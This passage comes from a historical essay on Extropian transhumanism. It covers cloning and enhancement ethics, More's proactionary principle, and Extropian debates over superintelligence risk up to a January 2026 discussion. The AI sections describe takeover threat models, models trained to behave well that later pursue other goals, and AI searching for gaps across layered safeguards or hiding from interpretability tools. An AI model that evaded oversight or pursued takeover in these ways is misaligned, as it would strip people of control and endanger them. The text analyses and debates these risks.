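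Kass also argued that parents who cloned someone would choose a child's entire genetic make-up, and would probably expect her to turn out like the original. He added that the first cloned children would be subjects in a dangerous experiment they could not consent to. Max More's defence of experimenting on oneself does not cover experiments on children. In July 2002 the Council unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children. It split over cloning for research, voting 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium.

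The Council's next major subject was enhancement, meaning the use of medicine to improve people who are not ill. In *Beyond Therapy* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2003), it named four main concerns. People might lose respect for what nature has given them, and an achievement that depends on a drug might be less their own. Enhancement might also weaken a person's identity, or lead people to pursue one good, such as a better mood, instead of a full life. The Council organized the report by human desires, such as "ageless bodies, or happy souls", rather than by technology. *Beyond Therapy* proposed no new laws, and the Council noted that not every member shared every concern.

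*Beyond Therapy*, a review in *Commentary*, singled out the Council's comparison of enhancement with steroids in sport, which leads to an argument that libertarians find hard to answer. If one sprinter takes steroids, the others must take them too or lose. Once they all do, they all bear the health risk and none has gained an advantage. Each chose freely, yet each would have been better off under a ban. The same could happen with students and stimulants. The argument works for anything people value because it puts them ahead of others, but much less well for a longer life or protection from dementia, which are worth having even if everyone else has them.

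Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist whom Kass brought onto the Council, made the political case in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, and that they might stop believing this if rich families could buy superior abilities for their descendants. He wanted regulators to permit treatment and restrict enhancement. Critics could reply that people already have equal rights despite differing greatly in intelligence and strength. Fukuyama could answer that these differences are scattered across families and classes. A hereditary caste that really was more capable would be new, and its members might see no reason to treat everyone else as equals. This danger was speculative, as were most of the benefits that the Extropians expected.

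In an essay published in *The New Atlantis* alongside Schaub's *Methuselah and Us*, the political scientist Charles Rubin feared that people with godlike powers could do so much harm that they would come to welcome "gentle, if radically dehumanizing, control". If so, unrestricted technology might leave people less free than the restrictions the Extropians opposed would.

### The Progress Action Coalition and the Vital Progress Summit

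The Extropians had begun to organise shortly before Bush's announcement. In June 2001 they met in San Jose for their fifth conference, which the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* presents as part of a plan "to mount a cultural counter-offensive". Natasha Vita-More introduced the Progress Action Coalition (Pro-Act) there, which she had set up with Max More and three others. Pro-Act was meant to bring together groups that would answer opponents of new technology, including Joy, Greenpeace and the Green Party, for which Vita-More had once won an election.

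Angelica (2001) described the mood in *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites*. Ronald Bailey, the science writer for *Reason*, complained that environmentalists and opponents of abortion had joined forces against cloning. Robert Bradbury won applause by telling the other side that they had "the blood of billions of people" on their hands. Greg Burch, a lawyer and the institute's vice-president, thought conflict with people like Kass was unavoidable because the limits they wanted were incompatible with the Extropians' belief in individual autonomy. Vita-More was more conciliatory, telling Angelica that many worries about corporate power, modified food and control over human genes were "valid to a degree", though she thought they were shaped more by ideology and fear than by knowledge.

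According to Vita-More's *ANNOUNCE* (2001), Pro-Act's first project was a moderated email forum. A day after her message, Samantha Atkins, another list member, wrote that so far she had seen little more than a one-page website without links. In 2002, Hughes thought the scientists around the Extropians could give them real influence. But he expected companies to avoid a group with a reputation as a "kooky cult", and he pointed out that lobbying would force its members to face how much science depends on the state.

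Stem cell funding was an awkward cause for libertarians because they opposed taxing people to pay for any research. The cloning bills, which included prison terms, were much easier for them to oppose on principle. But those bills also had far more powerful opponents, including the biotechnology industry and forty Nobel laureates, and Pro-Act probably did not affect the outcome.

The Extropians' next target was *Beyond Therapy*. From 15 to 29 February 2004 the institute held the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate where invited speakers posted statements for other participants to discuss. The speakers included Marvin Minsky, Christine Peterson, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and Michael West, whose company had tried to clone human embryos. *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (Extropy Institute, 2004) promised a reply to the Council, a "ProActionary Statement" against the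 precautionary principle and, later, teaching materials for schools and colleges.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, hardly dealt with the Council's arguments. He answered Joy again, along with the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had compared technology to beer, saying that one or two are good but you will regret eight. Kurzweil replied that this ignored all the suffering that further progress could relieve. He also wrote that an ordinary college laboratory already had the means to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he wanted society to give defensive technology its highest priority. His statement was a reasonable reply to someone who wanted research to stop, but it did not address the question Kass's Council had asked about what people should want from enhancement.

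### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The summit's lasting product was More's reply to the precautionary principle. That principle is a family of rules about acting before science has settled whether something is harmful, and it probably comes from German environmental law. Its two most relevant versions differ considerably.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They may still decide that a measure costs too much or that the threat is minor.

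The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of scientists and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in January 1998. They declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if they have not fully established cause and effect. The declaration does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

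More discussed both the Rio and Wingspread versions in *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005), but he quoted the Wingspread sentence without the word "fully", which makes it sound more like a call to act without any evidence. He then added a third version, without giving a source, under which nobody could introduce a technology unless they could "scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result". Nobody could meet that standard, and much of his case works only against this version. He argued, for example, that precaution would have left people without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. Under the Rio rule, governments would have asked what affordable steps could make X-rays safer. Early operators suffered burns and fatal cancers that shielding would have prevented.

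### More's six objections

More objected first that people who invoke precaution imagine the worst a technology might do and assume that going without it is safe. Second, he said they devote money and attention to speculative dangers while infection and hunger kill people now. Third, he accused them of treating restrictions as harmless. He argued that because richer countries are healthier, a rule that slows growth causes deaths, though nobody will blame the rule for them. Fourth, he said they forget the benefits of technology and trust nature too much. He cited the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all the dangerous chemicals people consume are natural.

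The third objection is the best of these, and you need not be a transhumanist to accept it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the precautionary principle "deeply incoherent" for a similar reason, as Holbrook and Briggle (2013) report in *Knowing and acting*. Strict testing keeps both bad and good medicines from patients, so a cautious person has reason both to demand it and to oppose it. The history of drug regulation supports both sides. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the maker's evidence inadequate. The drug caused thousands of severe birth defects in countries that allowed it.

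More's fifth objection was that precaution "illegitimately" shifts the burden of proof by casting innovators as reckless, so that activists can get their way without evidence. Some activists did want this. In Reason's *Rebels Against the Future*, an activist named Teitel admitted to wanting to shut biotechnology down, but found it politically safer to ask for proof of safety, which researchers could never supply. More's own principle puts the burden on those who want restrictions, but he never explained why it belongs there.

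Finally, More preferred the common law, under which people who injure others pay damages according to how foreseeable the risk was. He compared precaution to getting an injunction without going to court. Lawsuits work well when a victim can identify who caused the harm and that person can afford to pay. They work badly for pollution with many sources, and they can't address human extinction because no one would be left to sue.

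### The ten components

More put his alternative in a short paragraph about the value of "people's freedom to innovate technologically", then unpacked it into components. Version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, announces nine and lists ten:

1. **Freedom to innovate.** The burden of proof lies with those who propose restrictions.
2. **Objectivity.** Decision-makers should rely on available science instead of emotion, explain how they made their forecasts, and guard against bias by using disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and review panels.
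3. **Comprehensiveness.** They should consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology as well as the risks of whatever replaces it.
4. **Openness.** Everyone affected should have a say.
5. **Simplicity.** The method should be no more complicated than necessary.
6. **Triage.** Known and proven threats come before hypothetical ones.
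7. **Symmetrical treatment.** Technological risks should count the same as natural risks, and benefits should count in full.
8. **Proportionality.** A restriction is worth considering only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. Harms that people can adapt to count for less, and the restriction must be no larger than the problem.
9. **Prioritisation.** People come before other species, health before the environment, and immediate threats before distant ones. Decision-makers should also prefer certain threats to uncertain ones, and irreversible harms to passing ones.
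10. **Renew and refresh.** Every decision should include a trigger for reconsidering it later.

Much of this would have been familiar to a European regulator. According to Holbrook and Briggle, the European Commission had required in 2000 that precautionary measures be proportionate and that officials weigh costs against benefits and keep up with new scientific findings. Because the tenth component makes mistakes easier to reverse, it also fits the Popperian idea of an open society that More had adopted in 1998.

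Other components conflict. The ninth requires officials to choose the measure with the highest expected value by favouring more certain threats. Expected value already includes how likely a threat is, so this counts probability twice. Officials must also prioritise both immediate threats and irreversible ones, and More did not explain how to treat a threat that is irreversible but distant.

More promised equal treatment in the seventh component, but he ranked hypothetical harms below known ones without doing the same for hypothetical benefits, which can also be mistaken. In May 2005, two months before version 1.2, the South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang announced that his team had made eleven lines of stem cells from cloned embryos, matched to patients. By January 2006 his university had concluded that he had fabricated these results and those of his earlier paper on the first such line.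 Someone who followed More's third component in the summer of 2005 would have counted the loss of treatments against a cloning ban, although those treatments were much further off than they seemed.

More kept revising the text. The first draft, version 1.0 of *The Proactionary Principle*, had only seven components, and none covered openness, simplicity or review. In November 2005 he asked the Extropians' list to comment on an "almost-final version" (More, 2005). He had merged triage into prioritisation and added "Respect Tradeoffs", under which officials should let people with different values make their own choices where possible. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (More, 2008), he no longer gave people priority over other species, and he called for any restriction to be as narrow as it could be while still working. Reviews now had to come early enough for people to correct a mistake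 at reasonable cost. These changes made the principle more moderate, but every version put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions and ranked known threats above hypothetical ones.

### What the rules do in practice

More wrote the proactionary principle for cases like the following hypothetical one. A new technology would save 10,000 lives a year, but releasing it now carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills 500,000 people. Three more years of testing would halve that chance, saving 2,500 lives on average, while 30,000 people whom the technology would have saved would die during the delay. Releasing it now is clearly better, and anyone who considered only the possible accident would wrongly choose to wait.

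If the accident could kill all 8 billion people alive, it would be what philosophers call an existential risk, and the same reduction in risk would be worth 40 million lives.

| Deaths if the accident happens | Lives lost by waiting three years | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | Release now |
| 6 million | 30,000 | 30,000 | Equal |
| 8 billion | 30,000 | 40 million | Wait |

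With everyone's life at stake, waiting three years would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only one chance in 267,000. Weighing expected losses can therefore favour a long delay over speed, provided the delay makes the technology safer.

The bias towards speed comes from the two rules that More never changed. Suppose some experts fear the accident, but nobody can establish the 1 per cent figure. Those who want to wait then fail to meet the burden of proof, and officials proceed as if the risk were zero. That makes no difference in the first case, where release was right anyway, but it loses an expected 40 million lives in the second. Triage has the same effect. The diseases that kill 10,000 people a year are proven, while an accident without precedent is hypothetical, so the diseases come first however many people the accident might kill. Proportionality adds to the problem by requiring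 a significant probability. Officials might well dismiss a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, though it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

More had good reason to want some rule of this kind. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, give it a tiny probability, multiply by 8 billion and demand a halt to almost anything. He had accused Joy of reasoning in much this way, comparing him to Pascal. But it would be better to ask how good the evidence is and who could most easily improve it. With a new drug or organism, that is usually the developer, who has the samples, the data and the staff. This is a reason to put much of the burden of proof on developers when a mistake would be irreversible, and on regulators when people could easily correct it.

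### Critics, and a proactionary welfare state

Holbrook and Briggle, two philosophers in Texas, thought More had exaggerated the difference between the two principles. They argued that nobody wants to release a wholly unknown chemical everywhere or to stop all industry. Everyone wants some knowledge before acting, but they disagree about how much. More had written of letting flowers bloom and then inspecting them, whereas supporters of precaution want to inspect the seeds first. Holbrook and Briggle denied that this makes these supporters afraid of risk, because they want to turn an unknown danger into one they can estimate, and then decide.

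Holbrook and Briggle also doubted that people can decide much from either principle alone. In the dispute over fracking, the worst outcome for an environmentalist is polluted water, while for an investor it is a poor return, so both can claim to be cautious. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about solar power. A libertarian may also turn cautious when someone drills next to his house. On what Holbrook and Briggle called the cynical view, people use these principles to justify decisions they have already made. The two preferred to use the principles to start an argument about values. They also wanted to replace talk of the burden of proof with talk of the "burden of risk": who should pay to reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which dangers, and who must repair the damage.

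These are better questions than the ones More asked, and they apply well to cloning, where the child would bear most of the risk. But Holbrook and Briggle underrate the difference between the principles. Sensible followers of either will often reach the same decision when the odds are known, but people turn to a principle when the odds are unknown, and then whoever has the burden of proof loses. Officials still have to act while the discussion goes on, and the two principles call for opposite actions.

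In 2013 Holbrook and Briggle found no official policy that cited the proactionary principle, and few academics outside transhumanism who had discussed it. The main exception was the sociologist Steve Fuller, though few Extropians would have welcomed his version. He revived FM-2030's division between up and down and called for a proactionary welfare state, in which the government would reward citizens for taking risks and protect people from the results when the risks went wrong. He wanted the state in charge because he thought corporations cared too much about profit to let people realise their potential. He developed the idea with the lawyer Veronika Lipinska in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014).

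Fuller's version addresses a weakness in More's, which left injured people to seek compensation from whoever had harmed them. It also shows that the principle has little to do with libertarianism, since Fuller kept the enthusiasm for risk and dropped the hostility to the state. But a government that pays people to experiment on themselves will draw most of its volunteers from those who need the money. It would also have to decide which experiments on human beings deserve a reward, the kind of decision More had wanted to keep from the state. Such decisions might lead to eugenics, which Fuller and Lipinska devoted a chapter of their book to recovering as a science.

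## How Extropians divided over artificial intelligence, 1996–2026

The Extropians mostly stood together against bans on cloning and stem cell research, but artificial intelligence divided them. Nearly all of them expected machines to outthink people and transform the world. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call people who expect this "transformationalists" and contrast them with sceptics, who doubt it. A sceptic has little reason to hurry AI or to ban it. For an Extropian, the case for either depended largely on whether a machine cleverer than people would also be good, and on how much warning people would get if it was not.

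### The fastest route to superintelligence

As a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed *True Names* from a library. It was by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the idea of the Singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky remembered thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, a few months after reading the book.

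He explained why he wanted speed in a 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas, which also involved Max More, Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom. His argument had four steps:

1. Questions about right and wrong have true answers.
2. A superintelligent machine would be better than people at finding those answers.
3. Having found them, it would be more likely than people to act on them.
4. It would therefore probably do the right thing, and would already have considered any good objection people could raise.

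If forced to choose between humanity and the machines, Yudkowsky would side with the machines. He admitted that his plan could be suicidal if values depend on who holds them. He also thought it dangerous to give a machine fixed goals, because one told to serve humans might later reinterpret "serve" or "humans". He preferred to let the machine work out the right goals for itself.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved abilities each time. People call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. He wanted the seed AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he considered nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and wanted a superintelligence to arrive first. A hostile Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI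 Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, lists among his failed predictions that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. In the plan, however, he treated 2010 as a deadline to work to and allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

Yudkowsky expected governments to interfere. Supporters should fight any attempt to regulate AI, he wrote, and evade the rules if they lost. The programmers might have to move to Australia or China, so they should keep copies of their work in several countries. If governments imposed a complete ban, the programmers could work in secret and submit code anonymously, protected by Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP. He was applying the cypherpunks' methods to a technology that he expected to end human civilisation as people knew it. In July 2000 he and two supporters set up the Singularity Institute to build the seed AI.

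### The premise he gave up

In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom had already rejected the third step of Yudkowsky's argument. He thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel against its original goals and choose worthier ones. He held that a superintelligence could, in principle, have no goal except turning the universe's matter into park benches. Bostrom was not especially alarmed, because he expected a superintelligence to keep the values its makers gave it unless they made a serious mistake.

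The objection holds even if there are moral truths. A swindler can understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway, and a machine need not have even the little conscience that sometimes troubles a swindler. Intelligence helps an agent find out what is true and get what it wants, but something else has to determine what it wants.

Yudkowsky came to this view in stages. By 2001 he accepted that builders would have to design an AI to be friendly to people, but he did not yet believe that they could fail. His 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes the final change. Even after admitting that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he had assumed that any AI emerging from an intelligence explosion would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". In late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals and concluded that, to the extent they made sense, they would have destroyed the world. In *Yudkowsky's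 Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the end of this process to 2003.

He also gave up the argument, which he had shared with More, that careful people should hurry because careless people would otherwise get there first. He now realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", since the best project in the world could still kill everyone. Getting there first is worthwhile only if the winner is likely to survive.

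He concluded that the only rule that could have saved his earlier self was to refuse to proceed until he knew it was safe. This is the strong precautionary principle applied to a single technology. As a general rule, it would stop nearly everything, as More had complained. It is much easier to defend for a machine that might kill everyone on the first mistake, but only if that danger is real, which other Extropians disputed.

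Yudkowsky did not yet want a ban. He and his institute turned to research, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he still doubted that any law could delay AI for long.

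### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Bostrom had never shared the hostility to government common on the list. In 1998, More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and others helped him draft a declaration for the World Transhumanist Association. They wrote that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology to needless prohibitions, and also tragic if a technological disaster made intelligent life extinct. They wanted a social order that could carry out responsible decisions, which More's Extropian Principles of the same year had not called for.

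In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Bostrom defined such risks as dangers that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. He thought the chance of such a disaster was at least 25 per cent. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning the solar system into a giant calculator. He stressed that people cannot deal with such risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. This removes the main support for More's case against regulators, which relied on free people making mistakes, noticing them and sharing what they learned.

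Bostrom still agreed with More that a ban on a profitable technology would probably fail, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Governments could, for instance, fund vaccines and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons. Under this approach, a law that delayed a weapon by five years might be enough if a vaccine were ready in four, whereas Bill Joy's relinquishment required preventing the weapon permanently.

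It is hard to decide which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. In 2002 Bostrom himself counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given the same reason for developing superintelligence quickly. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the greater threat can apply the same principle and conclude that it should come last.

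Bostrom's next paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), started with a seemingly overwhelming argument for speed. The group of galaxies around our own contains perhaps 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each lived a hundred years, every century of delay in settling those stars would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or about 30 trillion fewer for each second of delay.

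He then argued that anyone who takes these numbers seriously should put safety first. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If people could use them for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

If only people already alive count, the same one-point cut in risk justifies a delay of only about a year. Nearly all the difference comes from counting people who do not yet exist and may never. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create a happy person wrongs anyone. Bostrom acknowledged that those who care only about existing people have more reason to want speed. Max More was thinking of existing people when he called ageing a "serial extinction", so he and Bostrom disagreed partly about whose lives count.

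### Would the takeoff be sudden?

Hanson made the most persistent objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1998 he pointed out that it depends on the unstated assumption that each improvement is as hard as the last. If so, an engineer that repeatedly made itself 1 per cent smarter would finish each round faster than the one before, and its intelligence would reach infinity on a definite date. But people usually make the easiest improvements first, so each round might be harder than the last.

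Much depends on this. Suppose the first 1 per cent gain takes a month, and doubling the engineer's intelligence takes seventy rounds.

| Each round compared with the last | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 51 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 1% harder | 70 months | 70 months | 70 months |
| 2% harder | 100 months | 200 months | 400 months |

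If each round of improvement is as hard as the last, intelligence becomes infinite after 101 months. If each round is 1 per cent harder, growth is steady, and if each is 2 per cent harder, growth keeps slowing. Nobody knew which assumption was right for AI, so Hanson relied on other cases. Schools teach the most useful ideas first, and extra years of study add less and less. Factory workers get better with practice, but their improvement also slows. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades, but chips had not begun to improve any faster, because designing them had become harder too.

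More raised a different doubt. He was confident that machines would reach human level, but pointed out that scientists with human-level minds had not found a quick way to make minds smarter. He added that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump from human level "the best objection raised", and conceded several times that More could be right. He answered that a program with human-level understanding would have abilities no human has. It could combine a chess champion's judgement with a computer's power to check a million moves, and perceive computer code as directly as people see shapes. Yudkowsky expected progress to stall until the program understood its own design, then leap ahead.

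Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question at length in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Hanson accepted that better tools help people make better tools, but held that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He also thought that useful ideas spread too fast for one team to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that a modest change in brain design had separated humans from chimpanzees, with enormous consequences. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment in thinking, and quoted Sandberg's complaint of "a notable lack of models". The philosopher David Thorstad later sided with the doubters, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

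The speed of a takeoff matters for policy because gradual progress gives people time to find mistakes. If AI systems improve over decades and many firms own them, early failures will probably be small enough to correct, and ordinary laws and lawsuits may be enough to deal with them. In a sudden takeoff, the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from. But slow progress does not guarantee safety, because people might hand over power to machines in small steps that each look reasonable and be unable to take it back when something goes wrong.

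More has kept to the view he held in 1998. In an interview reported in 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he again expected one or more surges, any of which might trail off. In his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, he published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He named several brakes: companies that are slow to reorganise, staff who won't share information, public distrust and differences between countries' rules. In the second essay, he asked whether people could keep change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion. The question is surprising coming from More, since avoiding one might require somebody to restrain AI research.

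When a reader objected that productivity growth had slowed since the 1950s, someone, apparently More, agreed in reply that AI had shown "no sign" yet of speeding it up. The lack of a speedup supports More's point about brakes, but it is weaker evidence about AI's capabilities, because AI could become far more capable before companies worked out how to use it.

### From research to prohibition

Yudkowsky's warnings that a machine could take over the world had an effect he did not want, because ambitious people could infer from them how much building one might be worth. Transformer's *Book Review* describes his claims about the power of AI as "intoxicating" to some readers, and mentions the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

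In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI models, with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. He said soon afterwards that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but that he might have been wrong about this. He had changed his mind about AI around 2002, when he decided it was likely to be lethal, but he did not campaign publicly for governments to stop it until 2023.

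In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow their models by training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses exactly what goals the models end up with. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system can behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it is powerful. A superintelligence with odd goals would use the Earth's resources for its own purposes and kill everyone in the process, so nobody could learn from the failure. They want an international treaty to stop further progress towards superintelligence.

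The title leaves out two conditions. *Book Review*, a sympathetic piece on the forum LessWrong, restores them by limiting the claim to superintelligence built under present conditions and with anything close to current methods. The reviewer agreed with the claim after adding "probably". A reviewer in Lawfare found it unproven, because the book does not settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile one would succeed, or what will happen before the first superintelligence exists. Hanson and More had raised the last question earlier, when they discussed warning time. These gaps seriously weaken the certainty in the title. They matter less to the case for a treaty, since people would usually refuse to risk everyone's life even if the chance of death were far lower than the book claims.

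Yudkowsky's critics also question his judgement. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* draws on old mailing lists and papers to argue that his record of predictions is worse than expected. That is a good reason not to take his estimates on trust, but the soundness of his arguments does not depend on his record.

### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Vita-More met online to argue about AI, in an unmoderated discussion arranged by Vita-More's organisation, the Human+ AI Project. In her invitation in *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that the public debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". The second position is associated with the online movement e/acc. Two published accounts describe the discussion. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a self-described member of "the transhumanist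 camp", while Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary. They largely agree about what the speakers said.

Max More argued that people must consider the harm of not building AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might prevent it. Of the roughly 60 million people who die each year, about 40 million die of causes linked to age. If AI ended those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would be as bad for people now alive as an increase in extinction risk of up to half a percentage point. A ten-year halt would be worthwhile for them if it cut the risk by more than five points. Yudkowsky should readily accept such a halt, provided people used the time to make AI safer. Someone who puts the total risk at 2 per cent should accept a halt of four years at most.

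More's other views weaken this argument. If institutions will slow the Singularity, they will slow the cure for ageing too. However quickly an AI invented a treatment, doctors would need years of trials to learn whether it extended life. Those trials might then determine when the cure arrived, so delaying AI by a year might postpone the cure by less than a year.

More also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people, when they might instead settle for good enough results or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky replied that an AI "with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" is as dangerous as an AI with one. He seems right that AIs could threaten people without sharing a goal, as firms that make different products can poison the same river. But AIs with different goals might also restrain one another. The computer scientist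 Mark Miller, a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, relies on something like this mutual restraint in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, a separate debate with Yudkowsky. Miller thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence took control, which he considers the greatest danger. However, rival AIs could equally well make a bargain that left people out.

According to Stellar Moments, More doubted that large language models would lead to superintelligence. He said they were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly new. The second claim proved wrong within the year, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

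Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked for many years at Oxford, took a position between the two. He thought nobody could prove a complex AI safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough, as stacked slices of Swiss cheese can cover one another's holes. If each safeguard misses one dangerous act in ten, and they fail independently, five of them together miss only one in 100,000. Sandberg conceded that the layers would still fail eventually. Their failures might also not be independent, because an AI that understood the safeguards could search for an act that all five would miss. Layers are therefore a sensible protection against today's systems and human misuse, but nobody knows how long they would work against something much cleverer than their designers.

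Yudkowsky's main objection was to "black box" AI, meaning systems whose makers do not understand their inner workings. Mindplex reports him as holding that nobody can inspect how language models do what they do. That claim is too strong, because interpretability researchers can detect some of the concepts and steps a model uses, although they cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers.

These models are therefore partly opaque. Yudkowsky can accept that and keep most of his argument. He compared interpretability to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter. The tools would have to keep working on systems that might learn to hide from them. The Mindplex writer answered that people are black boxes to one another too. That is true, but people share most of their biology, and no single person is powerful enough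 to overcome everyone else.

Vita-More asked what would happen if countries broke a ban. Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China agreeing that nobody may build superintelligence. If North Korea cheated, they would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if that meant a conventional war. Sandberg took the idea seriously, since treaties often shape what governments do, but he warned that AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than a nuclear programme.

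More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI, and that such a regime would itself threaten humanity's future. His objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. Inspectors could begin with a limited number of very large data centres, but as programs became more efficient they would have to watch smaller ones, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. A temporary halt needs much less surveillance than a permanent one, so supporters of a treaty have to explain what would allow the halt to end. Yudkowsky's example was also an easy case, because North Korea is much weaker than the two countries enforcing the rules. The example doesn't show what would happen if China or the United States cheated. In 1999 Yudkowsky himself had planned to move to China if America banned AI.

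Vita-More favoured merging with AI and giving some weight to the preferences machines express, in what she called "bilateral alignment". She thought the black box and other metaphors for AI risk left out the oversight and correction that shape real systems. Yudkowsky was more sympathetic to enhancing human beings. Many people start out friendly, he said, and others can check whether greater intelligence has changed them. He saw some promise in copying a hundred very cautious people into computers, where they could alter one member of the group, study the result and slowly make themselves smarter. He said this openly to an audience of transhumanists, although Truthdig accuses him and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about AI.

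Yudkowsky told the others that they disagreed about predictions, not values. This is true of much of the argument, including how suddenly AI will improve and whether safeguards can hold. It is less true of deaths from ageing, because people who agreed on every probability could still differ over how to weigh those now alive against those who might come later. More had also made a claim about values in 2000, when he wrote that mere survival was not enough.

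## From the end of the Extropy Institute to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, 2006–2023

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. In *Support our future*, a letter to members, Natasha Vita-More announced that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed". The website would become a library of transhumanism. The board thought Max More's proactionary principle was the idea that could do the most good, and wanted to build a network to promote it.

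A former board member, writing for Lifeboat Foundation, added that the institute had little financial support and was ahead of its time. Lack of money seems the likelier explanation, since a group that had finished one mission and wanted to begin another did not need to dissolve first. Sympathisers were polite but sceptical. A libertarian contributor to History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) was sorry to see such an unusual organisation "declaring 'victory'", and the longevity blog Fight Aging!, in *Chapter's End* (2006), treated the announcement as formal confirmation of something that had already happened. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* offered better evidence of success, pointing out that transhumanism was now prominent enough for Francis Fukuyama to call it the world's "most dangerous idea".

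The network for the proactionary principle achieved little. Over the next decade, investors, economists and policy analysts argued against restricting technology, usually without mentioning immortality or the Singularity.

### Stagnation and permission

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, was closer to the transhumanists than most other technology investors were. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and to research on ageing. In a 2009 essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, he listed "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual" among the things he opposed.

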